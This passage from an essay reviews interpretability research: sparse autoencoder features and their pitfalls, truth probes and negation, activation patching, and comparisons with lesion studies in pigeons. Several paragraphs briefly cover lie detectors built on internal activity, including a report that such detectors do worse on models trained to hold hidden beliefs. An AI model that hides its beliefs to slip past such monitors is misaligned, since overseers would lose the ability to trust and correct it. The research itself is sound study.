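A is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, and a is a list of learned constants. The function f sets most of the results to zero, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity from the features that are left:

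x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, with as many numbers as the layer has units, and b is another list of constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

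Suppose a layer has only two units, with an activity of (3, 4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly if their features have activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it alone with an activity of 5, so the penalty is smaller. If a layer often produces activity in these proportions, training will tend to create a direction for it. Researchers hope that such a direction stands for one recognisable thing, but the formula doesn't require this, because it measures only accuracy and sparseness.

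Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this hope on artificial activity whose true directions they knew. They made up 3,200 directions in a layer of 100 units and added about 20 of them together to produce each pattern of activity. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these patterns. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activity fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

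### Naming a feature by its strongest examples

Real sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to name by hand. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 features on a layer of a small language model and automatically labeled a sample of 200. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. A second copy of the model was then given the description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. Its accuracy was the feature's interpretability score, with chance at 0.5.

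This works like a transfer test for the label and is better than looking only at the strongest examples. But a misleading label can still pass if all the passages come from the same collection.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the examples that most activate a unit can be badly misleading. They studied single units in BERT, a language network, using four collections of text with more than 600,000 sentences in total. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections could have named the unit with confidence, but the name would have depended on the collection.

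Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained strong examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's units, 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random, and only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Because there is no reason to expect a random direction to stand for anything, these results give only weak support for naming units by their strongest examples. On average, the units had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

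Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so it has different sentences at its edge. They did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more common across collections. For a supposed Monet feature, the obvious precaution is to look at its strongest examples in several unrelated collections of pictures.

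Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features. One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room". It ranked English sentences with the phrase above those without it 99% of the time. On French translations, this fell to 64%, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so "English mentions of living rooms" would have been a more accurate name. Another feature picked out things connected with Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic label was about the names of researchers.

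A third feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, with a ranking score of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys used a similar shortcut when they relied on patches of red to pick out slides with people.

### Networks with random weights

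If a feature shows what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing shouldn't have it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

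The scoring method was somewhat informative. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. The random networks did better because they received the same input every time a given word appeared. Random weights scramble that input the same way each time, so a feature can respond consistently to one word. In one untrained network, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Features like these are generally easy to label, but they don't reflect anything the network learned.

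Trained and random networks did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. Unlike the random networks, the trained networks had some features that responded to many words and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

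Earlier comparisons had also favoured trained networks. In one, a trained single-layer network had clearly higher interpretability scores than a random one, and in another, sparse autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest networks, but it narrowed as the networks grew, so the problem may persist in the far larger models now in use.

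An experimenter can't compare a trained pigeon with one that has random weights, but could record from pigeons that had never trained on the paintings. Some of their visual neurons would surely fire more for Monets than for Picassos, because the paintings look different. Anderson and colleagues began recording after the birds had learned, so they couldn't compare the neurons' responses before and after training.

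### Simpler methods and random directions

A feature might come from training and still be no better than what a simple method could find. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks in which a probe had to use a language model's activity to decide something about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained some probes on the features of sparse autoencoders and others directly on the model's activity, using five standard methods. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on one part of the data and tested it on another.

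Probes based on sparse autoencoders did best in the first stage on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average result in the second stage. They didn't help when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, as with the French living rooms, these probes often did worse than a plain linear probe.

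The autoencoder probes looked much better when they were compared with weaker simple probes. When both kinds used only the activity at the last word, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the autoencoder probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the simple probes a good way to use the whole text too.

These tests measure usefulness, which is only indirect evidence of whether the features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even if someone could find the network's true features, they might give a probe only a slight advantage. They also found that a single feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences was much better than the simple probe at classifying sentences that a well-known dataset had apparently mislabelled.

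Korznikov and colleagues made a more direct check by preventing sparse autoencoders from learning properly. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed at random the weights that decide when each feature is active. In a third, the directions started out random and could move only a limited distance during training. They compare the best-known measures of quality as follows:

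| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's output without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That's fair, but the closest competitor was less restricted than the word "random" suggests.

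The third version, whose directions could move, came closest on most measures. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with one that was at a right angle to its starting direction. In a layer of about 2,300 units, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions couldn't move, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but these autoencoders still picked out known concepts about as well as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

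*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a check that ordinary features passed more convincingly. The researchers named each feature after the next word whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature was active. The name counted only if the word became more than four times as common as usual, and none of 16 deliberately meaningless features met this standard. The researchers then removed the named features one at a time. Of the 405 they could test, 45% had an effect specific to the word they were named after, compared with 0.5% of equally active features with other names. A name given this way is therefore informative, but the test left more than half of the names unconfirmed. Some of those may be correct, since the test didn't work reliably in the larger of the two models.

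### What defenders reply

One reply is that some of the measures are flawed and that better ones would show the value of sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several measures on artificial activity with known features. Two failed badly, and one of these ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A measure of how well an autoencoder picks out a known concept did much better, and scores on it generally rose with how closely the autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues, who had found that random directions could easily satisfy the same measure. Both results can hold, because a score can rise with quality and still be high for a poor autoencoder. In Chanin's tests, nearly all the trained autoencoders scored above 99% on the simplest tasks, although their directions matched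 the true ones only moderately well.

Chanin also cites a finding that is harder to attribute to the measures. When researchers trained the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, the two runs shared only about 30% of their features. If a Monet feature appeared in one run but not the other, it would be hard to say whether the network had that feature.

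In a second reply, *Position* (2025), a paper defending sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. A probe is the natural tool for those tasks. Sparse autoencoders are meant for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of a disease.

This is a good answer to Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of probes. Their punctuation feature is a small example of such a discovery, since nobody had set out to study full stops. They later found the same flaw with a plain linear probe, but the feature led them to it. The answer helps less with the random networks, because a researcher looking for unknown concepts needs to know which ones the network learned. Discovery also makes a wrong name harder to catch. Someone who trains a probe for Monets can check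 it against labelled paintings, whereas a feature that nobody expected comes with only its strongest examples and a guess about what they share.

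## Changing the input to test what a network's feature follows

The name of a feature is a guess about what it responds to, and researchers can test the guess by changing the input. They can change how the input looks but keep the property in the name, and the feature's activity should stay much the same. A supposed Monet feature, for example, should stay active for a Monet in odd colours. They can also change the property while keeping the input looking nearly the same, which should change the activity. The Monet feature should be inactive for a Picasso that happens to have a Monet's colours and layout.

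Turning a Monet upside down told us little about the pigeons, because we would expect pecking to drop whether they were responding to the objects, the layout or just the oddness of the picture. The best tests on networks use inputs for which the rival explanations predict different responses.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning a repeated surface pattern such as fur. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers removed the texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But networks tend to do badly with any kind of picture they haven't trained on, so the oddness of the pictures could again explain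 the result.

The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

People and networks chose from the same 16 categories, and the instructions told people there was no right answer. The table counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

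| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks tended to name the animal or object that the texture came from. This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because if the pictures had merely confused the networks, their wrong answers should have been scattered over the other categories. Troje and colleagues used the same idea to test pigeons, swapping the brightness of men's and women's faces.

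Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

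Another comparison shows why ordinary photographs had encouraged the networks to rely on texture. A network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its first five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for 10% of the repainted pictures. Texture had been enough for a good score, so the networks did not have to learn shapes during training. Similarly, a pigeon that gets food for following a low-level cue does not have to learn a concept.

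### Odd poses and rotated pictures

Networks of that period also often misnamed familiar objects in unusual poses, such as a bus lying on its side. These findings come from networks trained on one collection of labelled photographs, and they don't show how current models perform.

*RotBench* (2025) tested multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Each model had to classify a picture as upright, upside down, or rotated a quarter turn clockwise or anticlockwise. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised upside-down pictures more than 70% of the time, but every model did poorly at telling the two quarter turns apart. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may not have the same problem.

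Naming a rotation is a different task from recognising what is in a rotated picture. It is closer to the task Jitsumori and Matsuzawa gave their pigeons, which had to tell upright people from inverted ones. The invented pigeon's cue, the difference in brightness between top and bottom, could produce the pattern in *RotBench*. A model that relied on this difference could recognise upside-down landscapes, but it would have to guess which way a sideways one had turned, because the difference is close to zero for both quarter turns. This doesn't show that the models worked this way, but success with upside-down pictures alone wouldn't rule it out.

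### What "not" does to a truth probe

It is easy to change a sentence's meaning while keeping nearly all of its words. Adding "not" to a true statement, for example, usually makes it false. A probe that detects truth from a language model's activity should therefore change its output from true to false when "not" is added.

The low scores on negated sentences mentioned earlier come from Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. They then tested the probes on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training set, and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second attempt, they added the plain scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set.

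| Layer of the model | Plain facts | Negated facts, first attempt | Negated facts, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56th of 60 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52nd of 60 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The first probes scored lower, which means they were following something that often gave the wrong answer once "not" appeared. If they had ignored "not" completely, they would have labelled each negated statement the same as the plain one, and their accuracy would have been about 18%. Their actual scores were between 18% and 50%, so "not" had some effect on their outputs, but too little.

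Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. That fits the results but leaves open whether the model also represents truth somewhere.

### One sentence and its negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more hopeful explanation. They found that two directions were needed to describe how true and false statements differ in a model's activity. One direction follows truth in general. The other depends on the sentence's polarity, meaning whether the sentence is plain or negated. In their account, the activity for a statement is roughly

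activity = average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here t_G is the general direction and t_P is the polarity-dependent one. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The average is over statements of the same kind.

| Statement | Truth | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | True | +1 | +1 |
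| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | False | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | False | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany | True | +1 | −1 |

The last column is positive whenever the city and the description belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". For plain statements it always agrees with the truth, so training a probe only on plain statements gives no basis for choosing between the two directions, and the probe will normally use both.

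What such a probe does with a negated statement depends on how strong each direction is. Suppose that the two directions are at right angles and that the probe weights each by its strength, G for the general one and P for the other. A true plain statement then scores G² + P², and a true negated statement scores G² − P². A false statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. With some invented strengths:

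| G | P | "Berlin is the capital of Germany" | "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +5, called true | +3, wrongly called true |
| 1 | 1 | +2, called true | 0, no verdict |
| 2 | 1 | +5, called true | −3, correctly called false |

Both accounts can explain the mistake in the first row. On Levinstein and Herrmann's account, the probe has learned something like "Berlin and Germany go together", which adding "not" barely changes. On the two-direction account, the probe has learned this mixed with a real direction for truth. This account also predicts that someone who trains on both plain and negated statements can separate the two directions and use only the general one.

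Bürger and colleagues did this in several models. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* posted online, their classifier was right about 94% of simple statements. It also detected 95% of the lies that models told in more realistic situations, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe. A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction might be a mixture, for instance of truth and the language of the sentence, and so could fail on French. The reply was that this couldn't be ruled out, since nobody can test every change of input, but that the direction had worked on new topics and new types of statement.

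### Deeper layers, stronger models

More recent work suggests that the two directions are a stage in the model's processing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

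From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one, giving a ranking score of about 0, where chance is 0.5. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

The strengths of the two directions changed with this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. After that, the general direction was the stronger of the two. The rows in the table of invented strengths follow the same order, so the two-direction account explains the change well. Someone who looked only at layer 7 would have thought that the model had no usable direction for truth.

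Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model, so early layers can't explain their result. The age of the model may matter more. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model. They succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the models, not the probes.

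That is probably broadly right, but their standard for success was low because they counted any ranking score above 0.5. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B at about the depth where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures with that model may come from probing the wrong layer.

*Social Priors* (2026) applied Bürger's method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. The general direction ranked every true statement above every false one within each group, so the earlier failure on negation does not hold for all language models.

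A direction can have a high ranking score and still misclassify many statements. The same direction had a typical score of 0.96 on 200 other statements in 15 retrained versions of the model. But at a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, typically only half of the true ones passed.

### A direction for which kind of truth?

Passing the test with "not" doesn't show that a direction tracks truth in general. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that a model can't check by recalling a fact or two, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on these. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activity therefore carried some information about whether the longer statements were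 true, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that best separated true from false was nearly at right angles to the one they had found without the question. They tested only fairly small models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may be more consistent.

Changing the format of a conversation causes similar problems. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that a truth direction carried over well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence on how general these directions are. The limits are serious for lie detection. In *Did you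 lie?*, Cooney (2026) reports that detectors based on internal activity did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

The tests so far change what a statement says or what surrounds it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, mostly kept the meaning and changed the wording. They added typing errors, put sentences in the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by how badly the model predicted its words. In ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar.

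Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements. A probe trained on English might fail on French only because truth has a different direction there. Their result is stronger than such a failure because even probes trained on the altered statements had more trouble telling true from false. They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training text.

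I would only go part of the way with this — no single explanation covers all the changes.

A typing error in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the sentence, much as a coarse mosaic removes information from a painting. French and Spanish translations keep that information, so poor performance on them is better evidence of shallow knowledge.

A model's answers can also be a poor guide to its internal activity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Probes could detect whether negated statements were true almost perfectly in every model, yet several models answered poorly about those statements until they had been post-trained. Someone who tested only the answers would have concluded that the earlier models had no feature that handled "not".

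### A feature with holes in it

A sparse autoencoder feature can also fail such tests by activating on almost every input with the right property but not on a few that clearly have it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with features for the first letter of a word, because it is easy to check which letter a word begins with.

The penalty on total activity causes this. Suppose the word "London" produces activity of 1 along a direction for "begins with L" and 1 along a perpendicular direction for London. Two separate features would reproduce this with a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them could do it with an activity of about 1.4, so the penalty is smaller for the single feature. The L feature then responds to "lamp" and "letter" but not to "London", because the London feature has absorbed the information about the first letter.

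A related problem is splitting, in which one feature in a small autoencoder becomes two or more in a larger one. "Begins with L", for instance, might become one feature for capitals and another for lowercase letters. To detect this, the researchers trained a probe on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature raised accuracy sharply for L, which suggests a split, but barely changed it for N. Absorption was more common in autoencoders that had more features or let fewer of them be active at once.

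The network's activity still contains the information that "London" begins with L. The L feature doesn't activate on the word because of how the autoencoder divided up that activity. A researcher who relied on the L feature to find every L word would miss some of them, and couldn't tell this from the feature's strongest examples.

### "Reasoning" features and the word "wait"

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have looked for reasoning features by comparing activity on such text and on ordinary text. But written reasoning also has typical words, such as "wait", "but" and "let's". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the features follow the reasoning or the words.

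They set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. For each combination of model, layer and set of texts, they took the 100 features that best met the first requirement.

To test the second, they inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting responses as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features responded strongly.

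Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature was detecting and write examples to prove the guess wrong. Some examples were ordinary text meant to activate the feature, and others were reworded reasoning meant to leave it inactive. Gemini had up to ten rounds to succeed. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

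The researchers offer a reason to expect this. Suppose the penalty in a sparse autoencoder sets any component below 0.2 to zero. The word "wait" might add a component of 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself can take many forms, so its contribution might be spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. The two contributions are equally large overall, but the autoencoder would keep the first and lose the second.

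The results for inserted words are convincing. The score of 0 out of 248 is harder to judge, because a capable model with ten attempts might also find exceptions to features whose names nobody doubts. Running the same search on a feature for Italy, for example, would show how strict the test is. The tests also used text the model was reading. A model can read a worked solution without reasoning, so a feature that follows the model's own reasoning might not have been among the candidates. Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

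### What to conclude from a failure

A failed test often means that a feature's name is too broad, and rarely that the feature stands for nothing. The truth directions that work for recalled facts but fail for counting could reasonably be called directions for the truth of simple facts. The narrower name is useful because it lets us predict where the directions will and won't work.

In other cases, the errors point to a different property. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant is following texture, not a narrower kind of shape. A probe that calls "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" true is following whether the words belong together. The best sign that a feature needs a different name is that the new name predicts the errors, including errors on inputs that nobody used to choose the name.

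An exception in a feature's name, such as "begins with L, except in London", is acceptable if another feature demonstrably carries the missing information. But if a researcher adds an exception after every failure and can never predict the next failure, the name no longer explains the feature's behavior.

Concluding that there is no feature at all also requires that no other name predict the activity any better, and that probes of other layers and combinations of features fail to find the property. Even then, the property might be present in a form that these methods can't detect. The altered inputs must also be a fair test. If inserting any three random words into a text activated a feature as much as inserting "wait" does, the feature would be responding to the disruption rather than to "wait".

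### Features that hold across formats

Some features pass demanding tests. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes single units in CLIP, a network trained on pictures together with text. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to pictures of the word "spider". A photograph, a drawing and a printed word have almost no colours, textures or outlines in common, so the unit is very unlikely to be following a low-level cue. By contrast, a unit in an earlier network responded to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of them.

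The test also shows that the name "Spider-Man" is too narrow. The unit responds to photographs of real spiders too, so "spiders and things named after them" would fit better. Because of the link with text, sticking a written label on an object can make the network misname it. When a unit responds to both the word and the thing, its output doesn't indicate which of them is in the picture.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions such as fear. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that these directions track the model's reaction as a situation described by a user becomes more dangerous. We would expect this if the directions follow meaning, but a feature for alarming words would also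 become more active, because descriptions of dangerous situations often contain such words.

This test would be most informative if only a number changed. For example, "I took 40 of these tablets" is likely to describe an emergency, while "I took 2 of these tablets" is not. A direction that represents fear should be more active for the sentence about taking 40 tablets, but its activity should hardly change between "I counted 2 of these tablets" and "I counted 40 of these tablets".

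## Intervening on brains and networks

A direction in a network's activations can track Monet's style through every change of input and still play no part in naming the painter, because later layers might not use it. A pigeon's neuron could likewise fire more for Monets without affecting what the bird pecks. To find out whether activity affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene by changing the activity itself. In pigeons, they have mostly done this by destroying part of the brain.

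### Pigeons without an entopallium

Four years before the Monet and Picasso experiment, Watanabe (1991) tested what pigeons can no longer do after losing the entopallium (*Effects of ectostriatal lesions on natural concept, pseudoconcept, and artificial pattern discrimination*). The entopallium, then called the ectostriatum, is one of the visual areas from which Anderson and colleagues later recorded. The pigeons first learned four tasks.

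| Task | After the lesion |
|---|---|
| Food against objects that aren't food | No impairment |
| A pseudo-category of natural objects | Impaired |
| Triangles drawn by a computer | Impaired |
| One fixed pair of artificial pictures | No impairment |

Lesions in another part of the forebrain, the neostriatum, impaired none of the tasks. The surgery alone therefore can't explain the losses.

The lesion also impaired the triangle task. In a generalisation test, the birds seemed to have learned something more complicated than what people mean by "triangle", but not just a list of pictures. The lesion therefore doesn't separate memorised classes from other learned ones, which is evidence against the idea that the entopallium stores memorised pictures and the bird's concept of food is somewhere else. Watanabe concludes only that the entopallium matters for tasks that need a lot of visual processing.

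If that is right, the pigeons may still have managed the food task after the lesions because it was easy. Dim light can make a newspaper hard to read but still easy to recognize, and this doesn't show that reading and recognizing depend on different parts of the eye. The food result also depends on the materials. In a later experiment, pigeons had to sort real grain and photographs of grain from inedible objects and their photographs. Lesions of the entopallium impaired the pigeons' performance on this food task, but not their ability to tell real objects from photographs.

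According to Anderson and colleagues, Watanabe came to describe the effect as a "category-specific agnosia", a failure to recognise certain kinds of things, especially kinds that are new to pigeons or unimportant in their natural lives. Monet's paintings are both, so this account predicts that a lesion would impair the painting task. The simpler account based on difficulty predicts the same result.

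### What a lesion can localise

If damage to one part of the brain impairs performance on a colour task but not a motion task, and damage to another part does the reverse, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Cook, Patton and Shimizu (2013), in *Functional Segregation of the Entopallium in Pigeons*, looked for such a pattern within the entopallium. They trained four pigeons to find an odd patch in a texture, to tell two line figures apart whether still or moving, and to choose the display with the right shapes in the right places. They then lesioned the front of the entopallium in two birds and the back in the other two.

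The birds with front lesions got worse at the tasks that depended most on colour and form, but could still tell moving figures apart. The birds with rear lesions got worse at telling both moving and still figures apart, but little or no worse at using colour. This is good evidence that the two parts do different jobs, though each lesion was tested in only two birds, and one of the four was relearning a task at the time of surgery. Cook and colleagues used several tasks because a single one might miss a deficit, or make it look specific to one set of pictures.

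Even a clear deficit doesn't show that the damaged area represents what the bird can no longer recognise, because the area may only pass on information that another area needs. Pusch and colleagues describe experiments in which a simple classifier could predict, from the firing of 33 neurons in the mesopallium ventrolaterale, whether a pigeon was looking at an animate or an inanimate object. The same method found little category information in the entopallium. But the entopallium sends signals to the mesopallium ventrolaterale, so a lesion there can impair a bird's use of categories by cutting off those signals.

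Experiments on chicks show that activity in a brain area can change with learning even if the behaviour, once learned, does not depend on that area. A young chick imprints on something it sees, which means that it comes to prefer that thing and stay near it. *Imprinting modulates processing of visual information in the visual wulst of chicks* reports that imprinting changes how the Wulst, a visual area separate from the entopallium, processes what the chick sees. Recordings alone might therefore suggest that the preference depends on the Wulst. But destroying the Wulst after imprinting left the preference intact, while destroying most of the entopallium removed it. A sham operation had no effect. It is unclear whether the chicks with entopallium damage had lost the memory or could no longer see the image well enough.

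### Removing, adding and swapping activity

Interventions on a network can be much more precise. Let h be the activity of a layer, written as a list of numbers, and let v be a direction of length 1. The amount of h along v is p = v·h, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Researchers can change that amount in three main ways:

- **Ablation** removes it: h′ = h − pv.
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount α: h′ = h + αv.
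- **Activation patching** replaces it with the amount from another input, p_A: h′ = h + (p_A − p)v.

Suppose a layer has two units and the Monet direction is (0.6, 0.8). A Picasso produces activity (2, 1), which gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along that direction. A Monet gives 8.

| Change to the Picasso's activity | New activity | Amount along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
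| Steering with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Patching from the Monet | (5.6, 5.8) | 8 |

In all three cases, the researchers then run the later layers as usual and compare the network's new answer with its original one. If patching changes the answer from "Picasso" to "Monet", the direction can affect the answer. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, and it is directly relevant to the requirement that a network use a representation.

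Researchers can also patch all the activity of a component, such as a layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activity of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activity with the saved activity. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

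Unlike a lesion, these changes are reversible, and researchers can repeat them on exactly the same input. But removing activity can mislead in networks too. If most paintings by other artists gave about 2 for this direction, zero would be an unusual amount, and setting it to 2 would be a fairer test of what the network does without a sign of Monet. Finding no effect isn't conclusive either, because Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that some normally inactive components take over when another is removed.

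### The case for curve detectors

In the 2020 essay "Zoom In", Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used many kinds of evidence to argue that certain units in InceptionV1, a network trained on photographs, detect curves, each at its own orientation. This was one of the most thorough early cases for a feature in a network. The table lists their evidence and how far a study of a pigeon's neurons could match it.

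| Evidence | Could a pigeon study match it? |
|---|---|
| When a computer adjusts a picture to activate the unit as strongly as possible, curves appear | Partly, while the recording lasts |
| The photographs that activate the unit most contain curves at its orientation | Yes |
| Synthetic curves at every orientation activate the unit only near its own, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly | Yes |
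| As a curve rotates, one unit becomes inactive and the unit for the next orientation becomes active | Yes, with enough neurons |
| The weights leading into the unit form a recognisable method for detecting curves | Hardly, because it would require the strengths of the bird's connections |
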